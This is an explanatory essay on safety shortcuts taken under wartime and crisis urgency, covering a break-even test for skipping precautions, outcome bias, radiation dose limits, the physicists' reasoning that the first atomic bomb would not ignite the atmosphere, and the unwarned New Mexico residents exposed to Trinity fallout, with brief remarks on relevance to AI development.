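# Safety shortcuts taken under wartime and crisis urgency, and what they suggest for AI

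## What counts as a safety shortcut, and how can one be judged?

In wars, arms races and epidemics, governments have repeatedly used powerful technologies before anyone fully understood their dangers or could control them. Usually, officials feared that an enemy would get there first or that a disease would spread faster than they could respond, so they cut back on tests, warnings and protective measures that they would have insisted on in calmer years. Some of these decisions killed people, while others turned out well, and a few probably saved many lives. Developers of artificial intelligence now work under similar pressure from rival companies and states, so the older record has some practical interest.

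A safety shortcut is a decision to skip, shorten or weaken a known precaution, test or warning to save time. The term does not imply that the decision was right or wrong. An ambulance driver who runs a red light takes a safety shortcut, and is usually right to do so.

Failing to guard against an unknown danger is different from taking a shortcut. According to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, the German Roentgen Society issued its first protective guidelines in 1913, citing the deaths of radiologists. A radiologist who burned his hands in 1900 had no such guidelines to skip, whereas ignoring them in 1920 to see more patients would have been a shortcut. The distinction is less clear when someone could have discovered the danger. If officials decline to run an available test because it would take six weeks, their ignorance is itself the result of a shortcut.

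An accident also doesn't always point to a shortcut. A surgeon can follow every step of a procedure and the patient can still die, because the operation carries a risk that no available precaution removes. Some people also accept a risk openly, like a test pilot who knows the odds and could refuse without penalty but flies anyway. Acceptance counts for much less when people don't know the risk or aren't free to refuse it, which matters a good deal when those at risk are conscripts or families who live downwind.

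The main cases begin with the atomic bomb. Its designers had to decide whether calculation alone could rule out igniting the atmosphere. In July 1945 the US Army set off the first device at the Trinity site in New Mexico without warning the people who lived nearby. The plants that made the bomb's uranium and plutonium exposed workers and neighbours to radiation. After the war, governments tested nuclear weapons in the open air near inhabited land. Armies tested poison gas on their own soldiers. Air forces in the Second World War hurried aircraft and pilots into service. Deadlines in the race to the Moon contributed to the deaths of the Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 crews in 1967. The medical cases are the polio vaccine of 1955, the swine flu vaccine of 1976 and the emergency authorizations of the Covid-19 pandemic, which let doctors use products on less evidence than full approval requires.

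### The break-even test

Whether a shortcut is defensible depends on what waiting would have cost. Suppose that going ahead now carries a probability *p₀* of an accident, that the precaution would lower this to *p₁*, and that an accident would do harm *H*. Waiting has its own expected harm, the cost of delay, *C*. Going now then has an expected harm of *p₀H*, and waiting has one of *C + p₁H*. Going now is the better choice when

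*C* > (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *H*

In words: proceed if the cost of delay exceeds the reduction in risk times the harm.

Suppose that in an epidemic, a new vaccine is ready except for a six-week safety test of the first batch. The test would lower the chance of a contaminated batch from 3% to 0.5%. A contaminated batch would kill 2,000 people, so the test saves 0.025 × 2,000 = 50 lives on average. If the disease kills 20 people a week whom the vaccine would have protected, 120 people would die during the six-week wait, and the health minister should skip the test. If it kills five a week, 30 would die, and she should run it. Skipping the test saves more lives on average when there are more than a little over eight such deaths a week, so she needs good figures on the epidemic at least as much as on the vaccine.

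The formula compares only two options, but real decisions often have a third. Suppose a quick version of the test takes one week and reduces the risk to 1%. At the higher death rate, counting both kinds of death, the expected toll is 60 for going at once, 130 for the full test and 40 for the quick test. A minister who argues only that six weeks is too long has therefore not justified skipping the test entirely. Some precautions, such as a printed warning, take almost no time, so urgency is little reason to omit them.

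So far every death has counted the same. Now suppose that the contaminated batch would kill only conscripts ordered to take it, while the general public would benefit. One response is to give extra weight to harm that the decision-maker imposes on people who never agreed to it. If each imposed death counts three times, the 50 expected deaths become 150, more than the 120 from delay, and the minister should wait. Waiting is better at any weight above 2.4, but the arithmetic can't determine what the weight should be. An objector can fairly point out that people who die of the disease during the delay did not choose their fate either. Supporters of the extra weight reply that a government has a different responsibility to people it exposes to a danger than to people it fails to rescue in time, and that it owes those it exposes at least a warning and a chance to refuse. People who find that reply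 convincing often reject weights altogether and treat consent as a requirement that no expected benefit can override.

Permanence also changes the result. Vaccinators can work in stages and halt at the first cluster of injuries. Such a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for ending the activity, limits *H*, but it is useless against a harm that arrives all at once or cannot be stopped once it begins. Suppose the hurried vaccine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a virus that would kill two million people, and testing cuts this to 1 in 100,000. Testing would then save an expected 180 lives, more than the delay would lose, even though the accident almost certainly would not happen. Errors in the estimates also stop being symmetrical, because the minister can start the next morning if she waits and learns that the danger was imaginary, but she cannot undo the release of the virus.

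Nobody in the historical cases had numbers this precise. When the probabilities are guesses, the decision depends heavily on the burden of proof, meaning whether those who want to proceed must show safety or those who object must show danger.

### Why a good result does not settle the matter

Judging a shortcut by how it turned out can lead to what psychologists call outcome bias, the error of judging a decision's quality by a result that the decision-maker could not have known. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the man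 survived, and −0.05 when they read that he died. They had all the information that the physician had, and the instructions asked them to rate the thinking behind the decision.

The original study had only twenty students, but its finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even participants who thought outcomes should not count showed a gap of about 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

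The students in the first experiment also rated the operation more highly when the patient had chosen it, giving it 1.00 if he lived and 0.75 if he died. The same preference appeared in a matching liver case. This is evidence of how people judge, not of how they should, but it fits the intuition that a chosen risk differs from an imposed one.

Baron and Hershey allow two fair uses of outcomes as evidence. An outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker privately knew, which matters most when that person has a motive to conceal it, and it can improve estimates of the odds for the next decision of the same kind. How much it improves them depends on the result. In the vaccine example, an observer might think it equally likely that the true chance of contamination was 3% or 30%. If the batch turns out clean, which was likely either way (97% against 70%), the observer should now put about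 58% on the lower figure, barely up from 50%. If the batch had killed people, the observer should have put about 91% on the higher figure. Observers therefore learn much more about a rare risk from a disaster than from a single success. Officials who read each success as proof of safety can drift into what sociologists call normalization of deviance.

For the historical cases, the better evidence is in memoranda, minutes and test reports written before anyone knew the outcome. Wartime secrecy kept many of these from the public for decades, which is one reason early verdicts relied so heavily on outcomes.

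### Radiation: units, limits and a dispute

Several of the cases involve radiation, and their records use units that have since become less common. The roentgen, the usual unit of the 1940s, measures how strongly X-rays or gamma rays ionize air, meaning how many electrons they knock loose. Los Alamos Science's *Radiation and Risk* (1995) explains that the rad measures the energy that living tissue absorbs, and the rem adjusts this because some kinds of radiation do more damage per unit of energy.

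| Unit | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Curie (Ci) | Activity of a material | 37 billion atomic decays per second |
| Becquerel (Bq) | Activity, modern unit | 1 decay per second |
| Roentgen (r) | Exposure to X-rays or gamma rays, in air | Gives the body very roughly 1 rem |
| Rad | Energy absorbed by tissue | 100 ergs per gram |
| Rem | Absorbed dose, adjusted for biological damage | 1 rad of X-rays or gamma rays gives about 1 rem |
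| Sievert (Sv) | The same as the rem, modern unit | 100 rem |

For scale, the average American receives about 0.62 rem of radiation a year, roughly half from natural sources and half from medical imaging. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis delivers about 0.77 rem (both figures are from Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development*, 2025).

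The makers of the first atomic bombs already had a safety limit for radiation. In the early 1930s experts adopted a "tolerance dose", a daily exposure that they assumed the body could take without harm. The international commission on radiation protection set it at 0.2 r a day in 1934, and by 1936 its American counterpart had settled on 0.1 r a day. The Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, applied the American limit to its workers. The danger of radiation was known by then. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* cites the illnesses and deaths of workers who had painted watch faces with radium, and the death of Marie Curie, which people had linked to radiation.

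The wartime limit of 0.1 r a day was loose by present standards. It allowed about 30 r over a working year, some six times the 5 rem that US rules now permit a nuclear worker. A single day at the limit gave about as much radiation as a member of the public may now receive from a licensed facility in a year. American experts halved the limit in 1949, to 0.3 r a week, according to *Maximum Permissible Dose*, a US Army medical training text. Condemning a wartime official for keeping workers just under the old limit would be hindsight bias, a close relative of outcome bias, but letting them exceed it was a breach of a standard he himself accepted.

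The tolerance dose also covered only rays that strike the body from outside. People can swallow or inhale radioactive material too, and the most important example is iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission. Its half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay, is about eight days. Only a thousandth is left after 80 days, but it lasts long enough to settle on pasture and pass through cows into milk. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make its hormones and absorbs the radioactive form along with the ordinary one. Small children are especially exposed because they drink a lot of milk and have small thyroids. A separate National Academies report on Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, attributes over 90% of the historical radiation dose from the site to iodine-131.

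In 1954 the American advisory body dropped the term "tolerance dose" and adopted the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely free of risk. The assumption matters for fallout, the radioactive particles that settle out of the cloud of a nuclear explosion, because fallout gives small doses to very many people. If a dose causes ten fatal cancers among 1,000 people, then under this model a hundredth of that dose causes ten among 100,000. The smaller dose causes none if it is below a safe threshold.

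Counting cases cannot easily decide between the two. About 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers in any event. In a group of 100,000, that is 20,000 people, and chance alone would typically shift that number by more than 100, so ten extra deaths would be undetectable. The strongest data, from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, fit a straight line down to about 10 rad. Below that dose, random variation obscures any effect.

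Critics of the model argue that cells repair small amounts of damage. A 2025 review by Idaho National Laboratory, which Reason summarizes, found that studies have generally shown no statistically significant harm below 10 rem when people receive the dose slowly. A small real effect would usually fail to reach significance too, so this finding is weaker than it sounds. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US civilian nuclear power, revisited the question under a presidential order to reconsider the model. Its proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, finds no scientific consensus on a threshold and cites a 2020 analysis that puts any threshold no higher than 1 rem. The proposed rule keeps the proportional model as the best available basis for dose limits but acknowledges that the true effect of very low doses could be zero.

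The same proposal would nevertheless abolish the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" beneath those limits. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes Emily Caffrey, a health physicist who thinks the duty had become ever stricter and too vague, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who fears that companies will lose their incentive to protect people. The change could take effect early in 2027. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reasons for "urgent action" include global competition in energy-hungry technologies such as artificial intelligence.

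## How was it decided that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, three years before the first atomic explosion, a group of physicists met at the University of California in Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, led the meeting. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of Los Alamos, lists nine people there, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. The group spent much of its time on a larger weapon that Teller had in mind. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller wanted to use the heat of a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, or join together, which also releases energy. His fuel was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

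Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth.

In a 1991 interview, printed in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton ran the Chicago laboratory that was developing reactors to make plutonium. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men talked it over at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. Compton later recalled that they concluded further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not burn.

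Meanwhile, Bethe had calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found this "just incredibly unlikely". He thought this quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer once he was back. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, who did a much fuller calculation that Bethe believed settled the question.

Shortly before the Trinity test in July 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe said that Fermi never believed it would and wanted to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that morning that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. But James Conant, a senior administrator of the bomb programme, wrote that when the white light lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

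### What the physicists had on paper by July 1945

Much of this story comes from memory, and Bethe was speaking almost half a century later. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the surviving technical report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity and too late to guide the decision. Some accounts, such as *forestalling atmospheric ignition*, date it to six months before the test, which makes it look like the basis for approving the test.

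The best evidence for an earlier calculation is a short passage by Hawkins and colleagues. They write that physicists gave the danger "the most careful attention" early in the project and identified nitrogen fusion as the easiest reaction to start. The physicists assumed that nitrogen reacted as readily as theory allowed. Even at about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about 100 times the temperature at which they expected deuterium to start burning, and an even larger multiple of the temperature of a fission bomb.

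This passage is also a later summary, since Hawkins signed the preface to his volume in August 1946. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943, but it is known mainly through references to it. A serious calculation seems very likely to have existed well before the test. It is much less clear how complete it was and who outside the theoretical group read it. Bethe said that Compton saw neither his work nor Konopinski's.

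### Why the hot air would cool

The 1946 report compares two rates. The first is the rate at which fusion would add energy to a region of very hot air. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at enormous speed. The most energetic fusion reaction that the physicists thought likely produces a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt is a tiny unit of energy used for single particles. Physicists also use it for temperature, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.

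The second rate is the rate at which the hot air would lose energy. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them. The electrons swerve as they fly past nuclei, and each time they swerve they give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and take their energy with them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

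The hot region cools and the reaction dies out if the safety factor is above 1, but the region would keep getting hotter if it is below 1. At a safety factor of 60, fusion replaces one unit of energy for every 60 that the air radiates away.

The safety factor shrinks as the temperature rises, because fusion speeds up faster than the energy losses do. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* puts the factor's lowest value at about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees, and calls this disquieting. A 60% margin would be thin protection for the human race on its own, but the calculation included several other margins.

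Nobody had measured how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* used the full geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which assumes that every direct hit causes fusion. This choice followed the paper's policy of deliberately exaggerating the danger wherever there was uncertainty. Because the energy gained is proportional to the cross-section, a true value of 1 barn would double the lowest safety factor to 3.2.

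Another safety margin was the size of the region that a bomb would have to heat. The helium nuclei from the reaction would travel about 57 metres through air before stopping, so in a much smaller hot region, most of them would carry their energy out into cold air. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that at most 1% of it would. The Trinity bomb released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT, which corresponds to roughly one kilogram of fissioned material, so it fell short by a factor of about a hundred million.

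A much larger bomb would heat a ball of air so big that many of the X-rays would hit electrons on their way out. On average, the X-rays would gain energy from these collisions and carry it away, cooling the air even faster. This process is called Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton whom Oppenheimer had gone to see. It becomes important at just the size where the ball could otherwise hold its heat.

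Later measurements supported the calculation. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that the cross-section for nitrogen was smaller than the value assumed in 1946. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who helped make the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the government wanted them. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory reexamined the problem and concluded that no nuclear explosion could ignite the air or the oceans. Igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

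"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", the 1946 report, was less certain. Its summary said that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air "impossible", but its last page said only that it was "unreasonable to expect" one. It left open a distant chance that the air might burn in some less simple way that had not been analysed. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. By then, three atomic bombs had exploded over land and two more in the Pacific.

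### Did Compton accept odds of three in a million?

The best-known number in the story, a chance of approximately three in a million of vaporizing the earth, has a weak source. It comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, written 17 years after the talk by the lake, in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck paraphrased what Compton had told her. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have refused to proceed if calculation had put the chance above that number, and that the answer came out slightly lower.

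Horgan misstates the figure as one in three million, which is nine times too small. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) contains the same error, and also describes the "Compton constant" that the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed for AI.

In 1975, H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, brought the original number back to public attention by citing it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote.

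Bethe was probably right that no calculation produced the figure. The physics gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and no formula converts a safety factor of 60 into odds. If Compton did speak of three in a million, he was most likely describing how far he trusted the theorists. Bethe's reply goes too far, because it is reasonable to put a number on that trust. The reaction is either physically possible or not, but a person deciding whether to fire the bomb also has to consider whether the physicists have made a mistake.

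If Compton did set this threshold, he was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. By common estimates, the Second World War killed at least 50 million people in six years, an average of more than 20,000 a day. Under the break-even test, someone who expected the bomb to end the war could have accepted those odds to avoid even one day's delay.

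That result is a reason to distrust the arithmetic, which counts human extinction as 2.3 billion deaths and gives no weight to anyone who would have been born later. It also treats the people of Brazil or Sweden, who had no say and little to gain, the same as citizens of the country building the bomb. Anyone who gives weight to future generations or to consent would set the limit far lower.

### Was the checking good enough?

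In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously. Some teams would have dismissed Teller's question, but this one assigned first-rate people to it within weeks and made assumptions that counted against its own project. The team also correctly concluded that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

Ord objects to the conditions in which the physicists worked. Wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and the physicists badly wanted a bomb for their own country, so they had a motive to conclude that it was safe. A handful of scientists in one nation also decided for everyone else that the calculations had been checked enough.

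The lack of review matters because a calculation that shows a tiny risk is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. If there was a 1 in 100 chance that the argument had a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition if it did, the overall risk would have been at least 1 in 100,000, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Ord thinks a flaw was quite possible, and points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which Los Alamos scientists underestimated a bomb's yield by a factor of three because they had left out a reaction.

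That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an error by a factor of three, or even a thousand, would have made no difference to a bomb that was a hundred million times too small. A mistake in the basic physics could have mattered, such as overlooking a "less simple" way of burning. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risks had been greater at the first atomic test because the conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

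In March 1946 an outsider raised the problem of review. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics with no expertise in nuclear reactions, had heard about plans to explode a bomb under water. He wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of igniting the sea looked "exceedingly weak". He was less afraid of that happening than of the public learning how thin the evidence was and turning against science.

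Giving up the American bomb would not necessarily have removed the danger. As Ord notes, if Teller had been right, a German test could also have destroyed the world. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later wrote that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with certainty and had never got a final answer.

The Americans did take a safety shortcut in one respect. Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that experiments were needed, but at the time of Trinity nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. However, the theorists had already assumed that nearly every collision caused fusion. A measurement could hardly have shown a greater danger, so waiting for one would have added little safety.

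An independent check of the reasoning would have been more useful. Ord suggests having a second team work on the problem independently, and a "red team" make the strongest possible case against proceeding. Neither needed to delay the bomb, since almost three years passed between Teller's question and the test. Secrecy ruled out most of the world's physicists, but plenty of people at Los Alamos already knew about the project. Oppenheimer could have taken a few of them off other work for a few weeks to look for mistakes.

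## Why were people near the Trinity test not warned?

The first atomic bomb test spread radioactive dust over ranches and villages in New Mexico whose residents knew nothing about the test. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had dismissed the idea of warning them because he thought the danger would be small in the right weather and wanted to keep the bomb secret from Japan. His fear of lawsuits led to many of the precautions that the Army did take.

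### What the planners knew

Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of the test, considered eight sites in 1944. According to a review of Los Alamos documents for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the scientists wanted flat ground, clear weather and a place far from towns but close to Los Alamos. Groves added that no Native Americans should live there, because he did not want to deal with the Secretary of the Interior. He preferred a site in California until he learned he would need permission from General George Patton, whom he couldn't stand. He settled for a desert valley in New Mexico, at least 12 miles from the nearest homes to the north and west and 27 to 30 miles from the nearest towns. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, downwinders, the people who lived where the fallout came down, estimate that thousands lived within 50 miles.

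In March 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls predicted that wind would spread radioactive material from an atomic bomb. They wrote that an organization should measure the danger area and warn people to stay out. Tucker and Alvarez (2019) argue in *Trinity* that the project's leaders lost sight of this advice. In May 1945, the test team held a rehearsal with 108 tons of ordinary explosives and a little radioactive solution. Only 2% of the radioactivity stayed in and around the crater, and the rest went up in the cloud.

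On 16 June, Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned Bainbridge of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. They thought a person in the area could receive about 22 roentgens within hours (National Security Archive, 2024), equal to 220 days of exposure at the tolerance dose of 0.1 roentgens a day. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people had believed them.

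James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, took a safety plan to Groves in Tennessee. By Nolan's account, Groves asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", after the newspaper owner, and seemed angry that he had brought up contamination. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, had to step in before Groves would approve the plan. Tucker and Alvarez write that Warren persuaded Groves by pointing to the risk of lawsuits. This is plausible, since Groves's first questions at a briefing in April had been about legal matters.

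Army intelligence agents then tried to find and map everyone living within 40 miles. Radiation monitors waited with their cars in four towns and at a guard post near the site. Other agents took recording instruments to towns up to 100 miles away, partly to give the Army evidence against damage claims. Maag and Rohrer, in *Project Trinity, 1945-1946*, report that an evacuation detachment of 144 to 160 men had tents, vehicles and enough supplies to keep 450 people for two days. As a cover story, the Army planned to announce that an ammunition dump had exploded and, if people had to leave their homes, that the dump had contained gas shells.

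Secrecy ruled out telling ranchers about an atomic bomb, but the Army could have warned them using a cover story. Its press announcement on the day of the test mentioned gas shells and said a few civilians might have to leave temporarily. Soldiers could have used the same story to tell families to stay indoors, keep their dairy cows off the pasture and cover the cisterns that collected rainwater from their roofs. Ranchers would have talked about the soldiers' visits, perhaps to reporters, but the explosion lit up the whole state and broke windows 120 miles away, so people were going to talk anyway.

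### Why the test took place on 16 July

Bainbridge's team first planned the test for 4 July. In mid-June Oppenheimer moved it to between 13 and 23 July, and on 30 June the laboratory's scheduling committee made 16 July the earliest date. Maag and Rohrer note that forecasters expected better weather on 18 and 19 July. But President Truman was about to meet Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam, near Berlin, and needed to know as soon as possible whether the bomb worked. Groves had asked for 14 July, but the parts would not be ready by then.

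Jack Hubbard, the test's meteorologist, expected thunderstorms on the 16th but agreed that the test could go ahead. Rain fell until 4 a.m., the hour originally set for the explosion, and the organizers put it off until 5:30.

The Potsdam conference lasted until 2 August, so Truman could still have had his answer there if the test had been delayed two or three days. It is less clear that waiting would have protected anyone. Drier weather would have lowered the chance of rain washing a lot of radioactive dust onto one place. But on 22 July Warren wrote privately to Nolan that if they had fired in a steady wind, as planned, there would have been "a high mortality". He apparently thought the shifting winds of 16 July had scattered dust that a steady wind would have laid down in a narrow strip.

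### How much radiation would have led to an evacuation

Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved a plan to evacuate people if their total dose would reach 60 to 100 r. The tolerance dose gives a sense of how high that was:

| Dose | Amount | Days' worth of the tolerance dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance dose for project workers | 0.1 r a day | 1 |
| Limit for people taking part in the test | 5 r at one exposure | 50 |
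| Evacuation threshold for residents | 60 to 100 r in total | 600 to 1,000 |
| Later estimate for the worst-hit known household | 47 r in two weeks | 470 |

The National Security Archive describes the evacuation threshold as some 50 times the daily limit, which does not fit its own figures. Two days before the test, Warren and Louis Hempelmann, the head of the Los Alamos medical group, set the limit at 75 r over two weeks. That is about 50 times the 1.4 r a person would receive in two weeks at the tolerance dose.

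Residents who had never heard of the test could therefore receive at least 12 times as much radiation as the staff before anyone moved them. Moving families can also harm them, which is a reason to set an evacuation threshold above a working limit, but hardly that far above it. The doctors were looking for the dose at which people would fall ill. Hempelmann and Nolan assured Bainbridge that 68 r over two weeks would certainly not cause permanent injury to someone with no earlier exposure. They were thinking of immediate harm rather than cancers that might appear decades later.

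Like the tolerance dose, the threshold left out dust that people inhaled or swallowed with their water, milk and vegetables. Ignorance is a poor excuse for this omission, because radium painters had already fallen ill and died after swallowing radium.

### Where the fallout came down

The explosion was two to four times as powerful as the theorists had predicted. For the first half hour the monitors thought the cloud was heading northwest, but most of it drifted northeast and dropped dust over a strip about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide. At 8:49 a.m. the monitors measured 6.5 roentgens an hour four miles east of the village of Bingham, a level they judged to be "getting close to the evacuation limit". In a nearby gorge that they named Hot Canyon, they measured about 20 roentgens an hour. This was above the 15 that Warren and Hempelmann had set as the highest safe level, but the Army's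 map showed no house in the gorge.

Radio contact kept failing. Arthur Breslow, one of the monitors, could not report his readings, so he drove to find another radio. He had forgotten his respirator, so he shut the car windows and used a slice of bread as a filter. When he reached a radio near Bingham, he learned that radiation was rising rapidly and that there might be an immediate evacuation. The National Security Archive states at one point that Breslow decided against evacuating. In its fuller account, he drove back to warn his crew and found that the readings had dropped.

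Joseph Hoffman, the chief monitor, released the evacuation detachment at 1 p.m. That afternoon a recording meter in the town of Carrizozo went off its scale, and officials discussed evacuating the town until the readings fell. The meter was very sensitive, and the level turned out to be only about 0.0015 roentgens an hour.

The next day, Hempelmann and a colleague went to investigate the Hot Canyon readings and found an adobe house about a mile away. An elderly couple named Ratliff lived there with their young grandson. The Army's survey had missed them and another family nearby. Mr Ratliff later said that the ground and fence posts had looked frosted for several days. Los Alamos doctors estimated the dose at the house at 47 r over two weeks, which was below the evacuation threshold, so the Army might well have left the family there even if it had known about them. The estimate did not include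 their drinking water, which came off the roof, and rain fell on the night after the test.

Over the next two years, doctors and intelligence agents visited the Ratliffs at least seven times under various pretexts and never told them why. The government had revealed the test right after the bombing of Hiroshima, three weeks after Trinity. Only about a sixth of the iodine-131 was left by then, so a warning would have come late to protect the thyroid, but longer-lived radioactive material remained in the soil and grass. Fear of legal claims probably explains this later silence better than military secrecy does. Hempelmann said in 1986 that a few people had probably received too much radiation but could not prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

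The harm to cattle was easier to see. Dust settled on animals grazing on Chupadera Mesa, northeast of the site, and burned their skin. Their hair fell out and grew back discoloured. Up to 600 cattle showed signs of damage, and the Army bought 75 of them for study. Researchers thought such burns required a dose of around 20,000 roentgens. Ranchers probably escaped such burns because, unlike cattle, they wore clothes, washed and slept indoors.

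In a 21 July report to Groves, quoted in the US Department of Energy's history *Safety and the Trinity Test*, Warren stated that no house his staff had checked had received a dangerous amount of radiation. He also wrote that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band almost 90 miles long. He advised holding any future test at least 150 miles from where anyone lived, compared with about 15 miles at Trinity.

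### What later health studies found

The first detailed, peer-reviewed study of the fallout pattern appeared in 1987, according to *Introduction to the Trinity Nuclear Test Collection of Papers* (2020). CDC researchers began reviewing the Los Alamos archives in 1999, and in their final report of 2010 they found that radiation levels in public areas had reached 10,000 times what is now allowed. This figure apparently compares the 20 r an hour in Hot Canyon with the current limit of 0.002 rem in any one hour. The peak was brief, and by early afternoon the level had fallen to 6 r an hour. The researchers also found that nobody had worked out how much radioactive material residents inhaled or swallowed, and concluded that too little was known to say how much people were harmed.

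The National Cancer Institute tried to fill this gap with a seven-year project, described in *Estimated Radiation Doses and Projected Cancer Risks for New Mexico Residents* (Simon, Bouville and Beck, 2021). The team used historical records, computer models and interviews with 210 elderly residents to produce the first estimates of radiation dose and cancer risk for the state's population. *Up to 1,000 'downwinders' likely got cancer from Trinity test, study says* (Wyland, 2020) reported that the fallout may have caused as many as 1,000 cancers, though the true number could be considerably lower. The institute attributed 9.7% of thyroid cancers among the 1945 population to the test, but only 0.3% of all cancers. It expected more than 70% of the extra cases to occur in five counties.

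These are projections from estimated doses and would be hard to confirm by counting actual cases. History News Network's *Cancer Cases Likely in Those Exposed to New Mexico Atomic Test* notes that New Mexico has no comprehensive cancer data for the first decades after the test. Even with that data, a 0.3% increase would be very hard to detect. Tina Cordova, who leads a group of downwinders, objected that the researchers had relied on an old fallout map when modern modelling might have captured New Mexico's turbulent summer weather more accurately. Medical Xpress' *Study* (2020) also quotes her complaint that "babies died and still no one is addressing that."

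### Did the fallout kill infants?

In 1947 Kathryn Behnke, a chiropractor in Roswell, wrote to Warren that she remembered about 35 infant deaths in the town in August 1945. Warren's assistant replied that he could find no relevant data and that the public was in no danger. According to Tucker and Alvarez, he had not looked at the state's statistics.

Tucker and Alvarez examined infant deaths in New Mexico, where the rate per 1,000 live births was 89.1 in 1944, 100.8 in 1945 and 78.2 in 1946. Infant deaths usually peaked in late summer, but the 1945 peak was unusually high, reaching 187.8 per 1,000 in September. They calculate that infants were 56% more likely to die from August to October 1945, and that chance almost certainly cannot explain the increase.

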